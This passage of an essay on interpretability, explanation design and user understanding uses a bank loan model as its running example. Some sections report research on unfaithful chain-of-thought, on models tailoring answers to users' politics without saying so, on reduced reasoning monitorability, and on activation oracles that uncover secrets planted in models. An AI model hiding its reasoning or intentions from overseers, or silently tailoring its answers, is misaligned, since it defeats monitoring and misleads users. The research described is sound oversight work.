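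Telling the models to name their sources and explain how each affected the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because silent adoption became more common when the preference was in the message. This measure also has a weakness, because an answer that agrees with someone's politics may not have been tailored to them, even though Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without any information about the user.

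The newest commercial models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which adds a different difficulty. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a large increase in the tasks the model could complete without a chain of thought. The model was also better at controlling what its reasoning text contained. A model probably needs this ability to hide its reasoning deliberately, but having it doesn't make the text unfaithful. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but still found its reasoning text legible and informative. Anthropic continued to find unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies published a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for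 a ranking.

### Unfaithful explanations can still help

A model's explanation can leave something out and still help people predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, measured how much explanations help by having other language models predict a model's behaviour with and without them. If a predictor got 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations would have eliminated 10 of its 30 mistakes, or a third. In the experiments, explanations eliminated between 11.0% and 36.5% of mistakes, depending on the model that wrote them.

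This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. But an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. The schoolbook account of addition correctly predicts that Haiku will answer 95, and it would predict most of the model's other sums. The predictors in these experiments were also language models, so the same text might be more or less useful to a loan officer.

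*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more doubtful, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. One reason is that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. If the bank's model cites debt on Monday and income on Tuesday for an identical application, neither letter alone shows what usually drives its decisions. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so a model may behave slightly differently when it has to explain its decisions.

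### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can translate a model's activations into words instead of relying on what the model writes. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering ordinary-language questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer a wide range of such questions. They started each oracle as a copy of the model it would examine, then trained it further to take activations as part of its prompt.

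A researcher records some activations from the target model and writes a prompt for the oracle, such as the layer number, three question marks and "Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

new h = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

Suppose h is (6, 8), with length 10, and v is (0, 2), with length 2. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying by 10 gives (0, 10). Adding that to h gives the new activation, (6, 18). The result would be the same if v were (0, 200), because only the direction of v matters. The oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers without anyone adjusting their lengths.

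Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target model's instructions, such as what tone they asked for
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predictions of up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones

The correct answers all came from known texts or labels. To test whether the oracles could go beyond these, the researchers used models with planted secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A method that needed only the model's text did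 better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

Researchers can check an oracle's answer when they have planted a secret in the model, but in ordinary use they have no known answer to compare it with. For example, the bank might record its model's activations during a refusal and ask an oracle for the reason. The oracle might detect from the activations that the applicant owes $25,000 and answer that the model refused because of the debt. Anyone who read the application could have guessed that reason. If the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode, the oracle's answer would be plausible but wrong, even though it came from the model's activations.

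Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this problem text inversion. They also list two other problems, which are that oracles invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. Their main remedy was a new set of training questions. They split the target model's reasoning text in two, gave the oracle activations from only the first part, and asked it about the second. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from reading the first part alone, so repeating that text was less likely to help.

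Together with changes to how the oracle receives activations, this raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The oracles still often invented details. In the secret-word test, asking the same question ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 100 questions, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 and 53. But an oracle that always guesses debt would pass this filter every time, so agreement can't replace a test on the model itself.

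Anthropic's researchers used independent methods to check findings from natural language autoencoders about Claude Opus 4.6. Doing so is sensible for any decoder, because its sentences are hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening on the model.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can also test whether a model can report its own internal state without a separate decoder. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Anthropic researchers planted a concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model could report it. They found evidence that language models can introspect.

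As with the coloured blocks planted in training images, the researchers know what the correct report is. However, a planted concept can also affect what the model writes about other things. If researchers plant "bread" and the model mentions bread, it may have detected something unusual, or the concept may have leaked into its answer. A convincing report therefore has to identify the concept as an intrusion, and the model should not make such reports when nobody has planted anything.

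This kind of result shows that a model can sometimes report on its activations, which Haiku's account of the sum might have led us to doubt. But a bank can't use it to judge how far to trust its model's account of an ordinary refusal, because a strong, artificial signal is much simpler to report than which of many small influences tipped a decision. Barez and colleagues list introspective interpretability as one of the field's six research orientations, and their survey has a separate section on validating self-reports.

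### Learning about a model by talking to it

Been Kim and her colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a model should help people understand it through conversation, much as a teacher helps a student, even though its account of itself may be incomplete (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*). The model would take the initiative, continue over several turns, and keep track of what the person knows and misunderstands, so that the person gradually forms a better mental model of the system.

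The examples are mostly hypothetical. In one, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles that introduce a strategy no human has used. This follows earlier work that taught grandmasters new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. In another, a model might detect that a loan applicant is comparing themselves with a neighbour, and explain the difference between the two cases instead of comparing the applicant with an average customer. Miller's findings suggest that people would welcome this kind of explanation.

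Kim and colleagues suggest testing the method by whether a person can predict what the model will do in new cases, or can use what they learned to improve the model or their own performance. They don't want to judge it by whether people enjoy the conversation. They concede that models don't know why they behave as they do, but they hope that a person's questions and the model's answers will uncover some of the reasons, as a friend's questions can help someone notice their own habits.

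The main objection is that a model might not cooperate, since one that is good at working out what someone believes could also mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept this, and recommend other methods, including mechanistic interpretability, for auditing a model that may be deceptive. They also suggest what they call open-model surgery, in which researchers alter a model's internals while questioning it, as a surgeon talks to a patient during brain surgery. For example, if researchers suppress the features for debt and the decision doesn't change, the result contradicts a model that still gives debt as the reason. In this case, the conversation only provides a claim for researchers to test through the intervention.

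Even a cooperative model can mislead people, as Haiku did about a sum with no apparent reason to deceive anyone. The results on political preferences suggest that a model that adapts its explanation to the listener may also adapt its answer, without any sign of this in the text. An applicant and a loan officer might then receive different reasons, or even different assessments, for the same application.

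Conversations are also hard to study. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the user's questions become part of the method, so the result depends on how the conversation goes. Two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may get different accounts of the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can check, and using language models to simulate users during development. A summary would make it easier to compare what two auditors were told, but it would come from the same model. A simulated user can't show what a real applicant understands.

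### One system, separate checks

Even if a bank uses one language model for everything, it needs more than one test to settle the three questions. Suppose the model writes, "We refused the loan because of your debts." To check whether the debts led to the refusal, the bank has to change them in the application or intervene on the model's activations, then see whether the decision changes. To decide whether to offer applicants the reasoning text, a short summary or a conversation, it has to compare these formats. To find out what applicants understood from the explanation, it has to ask them questions, because the model's fluency is no evidence of what they understood.

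A model that explains itself therefore presents interpretation and explanation together, but they remain largely separate problems. Chain of thought is a partial exception because the same text can be both a working part of the decision and something a person reads, so changing it for the reader can change the model. A bank that trained its model to write neater reasoning might get different loan decisions, or might teach the model to leave out the untidy reasons. With the loan formula, the bank could rewrite its letters without changing any scores. Davies and Bearman similarly warn that if developers penalise particular content in the reasoning text, the model may learn to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it.

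## The argument for treating the three as separate problems

A bank that hands everything to one language model still has to test what the model did, what to show people and what they understood. The argument for treating these as separate research problems doesn't depend on language models, though. It has three premises:

1. The problems have different objects. Interpretability is about whether a claim is true of a model, interface design is about whether a display suits a task, and the psychology of explanation is about how a person responds.
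2. Success at one neither guarantees success at another nor requires it.
3. Each needs evidence that the methods of the others can't supply.

If the premises hold, solving one of the problems doesn't solve the others, and neither does applying the same methods for longer. The problems can still affect one another. For example, EluciDebug's designers chose a model partly because it was easy to display.

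### Finding a cause and explaining it

Miller's distinction between causal attribution and causal explanation supports the idea that the objects differ. Attribution is working out what caused something, while explanation is giving someone an account that answers their question. In his view, a program that extracts and displays the chain of causes behind a decision has only done attribution. The viewer might be able to build an explanation from the chain, but Miller doubts that laypeople could do this for most AI models, however well a designer presented the causes.

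Suppose the loan applicant who scored 11 asks why the bank refused them this year after approving them last year. The full chain of causes for this year's decision is 10 + 20 − 25 + 6 = 11, which is below the threshold of 20, but this doesn't answer the question. Last year the applicant had the same income, debts of $13,000 and two years in the job, and scored 10 + 20 − 13 + 4 = 21. They were refused this year because their debts have grown by $12,000. The bank can give that explanation only if it knows which comparison the applicant is making.

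Some questions go beyond the decision. In one of Miller's examples, a program recognises a spider by its eight legs, and the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is about how the program learned, so even a perfect trace of the classification would not contain it.

Miller also writes that attribution is often the easiest part of the problem, because the causes are well understood and the model makes them accessible. That was true of MYCIN and is true of the loan formula, but not of large neural networks, where finding the causes has become a research field of its own. His distinction still holds, because finding a cause, however difficult, doesn't make it easier for an applicant to understand.

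### Whether the person belongs in the definition

Many authors would reject the premise about different objects because they define interpretability by its effect on people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". On this definition, a true finding about a network doesn't make the network more interpretable if nobody can understand the finding.

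In their review of 58 papers, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) propose that interpretability is the degree to which an insight makes sense given what its audience knows, which is close to plausibility. Even researchers who look inside networks have people in mind. Barez and colleagues call mechanistic methods "largely human-centric" because these methods aim at an understanding that humans can reason about.

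However, defining interpretability to include human understanding can't merge two problems into one. Interpretability then has at least two parts, and a bank can succeed at one but fail at the other. The three levels at which Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to evaluate interpretability show how easy it is to overlook this.

| Level | Who takes part | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without explanations |
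| Human-grounded | Any people, on a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the formula's decision |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in the model |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate after experiments on people have validated the kind of model in question. For example, counting the rules in a list is a sensible measure only if someone has shown that people understand shorter lists better. Even then, the count is a proxy for human understanding and doesn't test whether an explanation is true, since a short rule can misdescribe how a model makes decisions.

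*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, uses the same three levels but treats functionally-grounded evaluation as a check on how accurately an explanation reflects the model. The term can therefore refer to counting rules or to a deletion test. The rule about Tuesdays would do well on the count but badly on the deletion test. A reader told only that an explanation "passed functionally-grounded evaluation" can't tell which one it passed.

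Interpretability may also depend on people's goals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network may have no single correct division into parts, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the true one. The best division may depend on whether researchers want to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

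People's purposes influence what researchers ask, but not the result. Researchers chose to look for a "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they could have chosen a finer or coarser description. But whether replacing the Texas features with California ones would make the model answer "Sacramento" didn't depend on what anybody wanted or understood. Williams and colleagues themselves distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group, so its audience is very different from a loan applicant.

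### Success at one without the other

Two experiments give good evidence for the premise about success. In one, seeing the complete apartment-price formula did not make people better at noticing its mistakes, so a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the other, seeing a path highlighted on a large maze helped people reject wrong answers, although the researchers had drawn the paths and no real model was involved.

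The two kinds of success can be related even if the premise is true. Suppose a bank tests 100 explanations, half of them faithful. Of the 50 faithful ones, 30 help loan officers catch wrong recommendations, compared with 10 of the 50 unfaithful ones. The faithful explanations help three times as often, so faithfulness is worth having. But if the bank tested only for faithfulness, it would approve 20 explanations that don't help, and testing only for helpfulness would let through 10 that misdescribe the model.

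Some readers will object that an unfaithful explanation can't succeed with anyone. An applicant who wrongly believes the bank refused them because of a missed payment may feel they understand the decision, but they don't. If the bank asked them to predict how the formula would treat other applicants, they would look for missed payments and get the answers wrong.

This objection is partly right. To help people understand the model, an explanation must be true of it, at least of how its outputs depend on its inputs. But if the goal is something else, such as teaching a child to add, an account like Haiku's can succeed even though it is false of the model. Even when an explanation must be faithful, the bank has to test for that separately, because applicants who are satisfied with a false letter won't report that it is false.

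Another objection concerns models that people can read. The loan formula is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be inaccurate, and anyone who can do the sum seems to have everything they need. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that each introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models. Some of these papers relied on similar reasoning and did not measure how interpretable the result was, because its design was supposed to guarantee interpretability.

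Rudin's case for readable models is about avoiding false explanations and doesn't depend on this reasoning. The apartment formula was readable too, and that didn't help people catch its errors. Even with a readable model, someone still has to decide what to show people, and Miller suggests that even a decision tree could be paired with a second model used only to generate explanations.

### Why one kind of evidence can't replace another

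Even a good user study can't settle every question about an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, point out that an explanation may look unreasonable either because the model reasons badly or because the explanation method made a mistake. Suppose a loan officer sees "postcode: −15" and finds it absurd. She can't tell whether the network penalises that postcode or the attribution is wrong, and asking a hundred more officers wouldn't help.

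Tests on the model, conversely, cannot show whether a person understood the explanation. A deletion test can show that debt mattered most to a refusal, but its result would be the same whether the applicant read the refusal letter carefully, misread it or never read it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, the bank can't discover a misunderstanding by a method that never involves the applicant.

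### People name the circuits

Interpretability still depends partly on psychology, because people decide what to call the things they find. If ordinary human biases affect those decisions, a claim about a circuit partly reflects the researcher who made it.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while testing an AI system that analyses circuits automatically (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). They had planned to grade it by comparing its descriptions with those in six published analyses by human experts, but some of the disagreements turned out to be the experts' errors. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a small model called Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received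 the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Experts who judge the same features also disagree with one another. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to check machine-written descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, too many to read, so each expert judged a selection in about two hours and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The experts judged, among other things, whether a description matched the passages that activated the feature and whether those passages had anything in common.

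The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two experts each approve half of 100 descriptions and give the same verdict on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, because they would have agreed on about 50 by chance. In the study, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which researchers usually call moderate to substantial. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature meaningless.

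One expert read the machine's suggestions before looking at the passages. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The expert looked for passages about missing things, found few, and marked the description as faulty. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This happened with two more features. The other two experts, who formed their own view of the passages first, showed no such pattern. Three people are too few to measure the effect, but it looks like the anchoring that psychologists find in other judgements.

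Human judgement does affect interpretability findings, as the objection says, but it doesn't follow that psychological evidence could establish them. Haklay and colleagues showed that the label was doubtful by measuring where the head attended. Polling more researchers might have shown that the label was popular, but not that it was wrong in most cases.

Joshi and colleagues separate claims that people tend to conflate when they name a feature. A description that correctly predicts when a feature will be active doesn't show that the model uses the feature, for the same reason that a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Even a successful intervention shows only what happened on the tested prompts, and doesn't establish exactly what the feature means.

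Interpretability researchers could still borrow much from psychology. They could have several people name a feature independently, and show them the evidence before any suggested label. In the DECODE study, the pooled judgements of the three experts were closer to a reference set of labels than any one expert's, although one of the study's authors had settled those labels with help from a language model. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another, which avoids expert judgement. Such borrowing from psychology makes the names more reliable, but the causal claims still have to come from tests on the model.

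### Separate problems don't need separate people

The argument does not imply that different people should work on the three problems. Researchers form communities around shared training, conferences and vocabulary, and the boundaries between these communities often have little to do with the problems they study. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, even the study of what happens inside networks split into two communities. Mechanistic interpretability began with models that process images, while researchers who worked on language formed a community that was at first mostly unaware of it. The two communities had similar goals, and after some conflict they began to re-evaluate and combine their methods.

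A gap between research communities is therefore poor evidence that their problems differ, and people can work across it without treating the problems as one. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 definition of interpretability, later worked with colleagues on a proposal for having models explain themselves in conversation. They present it as a way to bring research on human-computer interaction into interpretability.

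The most obvious risk of keeping the communities apart is that the people who build explanations never find out whether anyone understands them. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. They compared the field to "inmates running the asylum", the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase for programmers who do the same with software.

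To check, Miller and colleagues went through the 23 items on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one survey of psychology and judged 17 of the others on topic. Three of these were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the remaining 14, four tested their explanations on people, including the EluciDebug paper and the paper that introduced LIME. Miller and colleagues also looked for influence from research on how people explain things. Four of the 17 papers cited such research, and a fifth built on it. They called the exercise a "light scan" and did not intend it to be comprehensive.

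Nauta and colleagues' much larger review covers 312 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, so roughly 16 of the 312 papers tested an explanation on the kind of specialist who might use it. As evidence, a third of all the papers offered only examples that looked convincing.

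Over those years, the share of papers with at least one quantitative test rose slightly, while the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. Many of the quantitative tests were of doubtful value. Among the papers that measured anything, the largest group measured only one property, often what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, or how well an explanation agrees with existing knowledge and beliefs. Coherence is a form of plausibility, so measuring it doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful or helps anybody.

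### Fewer than one in a hundred?

The most striking figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, in stages:

| Stage | Papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract mentions explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 | 100% |
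| Title or abstract also mentions people in an evaluation | 253 | 1.4% |
| On topic, after the researchers read them | 237 | 1.3% |
| Tested explanations on people | 128 | 0.7% |

Almost all of the reduction happens between the first two rows, where software matched keywords and nobody read the papers. A paper passed only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". Because the list doesn't include "study", an abstract that reported "a user study with 200 participants" would fail unless it also contained a listed phrase. A paper that described its experiment only in the main text would also fail.

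The true share is therefore probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues argue that even if it were ten times as high, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. But Nauta and colleagues found 22%, which is about 31 times 0.7%. They considered only papers presenting new methods at leading conferences, so the gap doesn't measure the error in the keyword search, but it does show that the error could be larger than tenfold. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 18,001 papers that the keywords excluded would give a much better estimate.

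The total is also hard to interpret, because not every paper on explainable AI makes a claim about users. A paper that presents a faster way to calculate SHAP values may claim only that the method is faster. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers use explanations to make scientific discoveries or to understand a mechanism, and that broad tests on people are probably unnecessary in those cases. They expect such papers to be a small minority, but they didn't count them. The search would also have missed much of the work on mechanistic interpretability, because it required either the abbreviation "XAI" or a word like "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning".

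Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution is fairer than requiring a user study in every paper. Miller and colleagues don't require that either. By this standard, the more worrying finding in Suh and colleagues' review is that 109 of the 237 papers (46%) mentioned something like human evaluation or user feedback in their titles or abstracts but involved no tests with people. Some stated that their method was explainable by design. Others compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier, which tests whether an explanation resembles a human's but not whether a human understands it.

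Suh and colleagues criticized some of the 128 papers that did involve people. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many used students instead of the doctors or pilots who were supposed to benefit, and some only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable.

They also repeat the mistake of saying that none of the 23 items in the 2017 scan included empirical testing. The scan's detailed results list five papers that did, four of them on topic. This means that 29% of the 14 relevant research papers had tested their explanations on people, which is closer to Nauta and colleagues' figure than to zero.

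Together, these reviews show that researchers often don't test explanations on people, but they don't show that the division between communities is the cause. Other possible causes are that user studies are slow and expensive, and that reviewers at a machine-learning conference may not ask for them.

### How DARPA's programme ended

DARPA's programme is a partial test of what happens when a funder does ask for them. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report in their retrospective on the four-year programme, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did the tasks alone, for example on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

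DARPA had intended to compare the teams on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a variety of approaches in different fields. The evaluators instead developed a system for scoring how well each team designed its user studies, including its choice of task, participants and measures. This probably improved the studies, but the scores couldn't be used to tell whose explanations worked best.

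The psychology team completed its review of theories of explanation, but Gunning and colleagues write that the planned computational model proved "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how explanation works, which helped researchers design their evaluations.

This failure bears on the boundary between interface design and psychology, which is the hardest of the three to defend. Both fields run experiments on people, often with the same measures. If psychologists had a model that predicted how well any display would work, designers could consult it instead of running their own tests, and interface design would become a branch of applied psychology. Nobody in the programme managed to build one. That doesn't prove it is impossible, since only one team tried, for a few years, but for now a designer who knows the psychology still has to test the display.

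The programme also produced some evidence against its starting assumption that explainable models have to be less accurate. Gunning and colleagues report cases in which training a system to produce explanations improved its performance, perhaps because the explanations gave it more to learn from. They don't expect this to happen every time.

Gunning and colleagues' main lesson about organisation was that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in human-computer interaction, experimental psychology or both. The retrospective gives no figures for this, and its authors include people who ran the programme and led its evaluation. Still, we would expect this if the problems are separate, because a computer scientist's skills would not be enough to solve all of them. They add that researchers tend to stay within one field and often need a push to work with people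 in others. DARPA had originally given the psychology to a separate team, but the developers who did best had people on their own teams who knew how to run an experiment.
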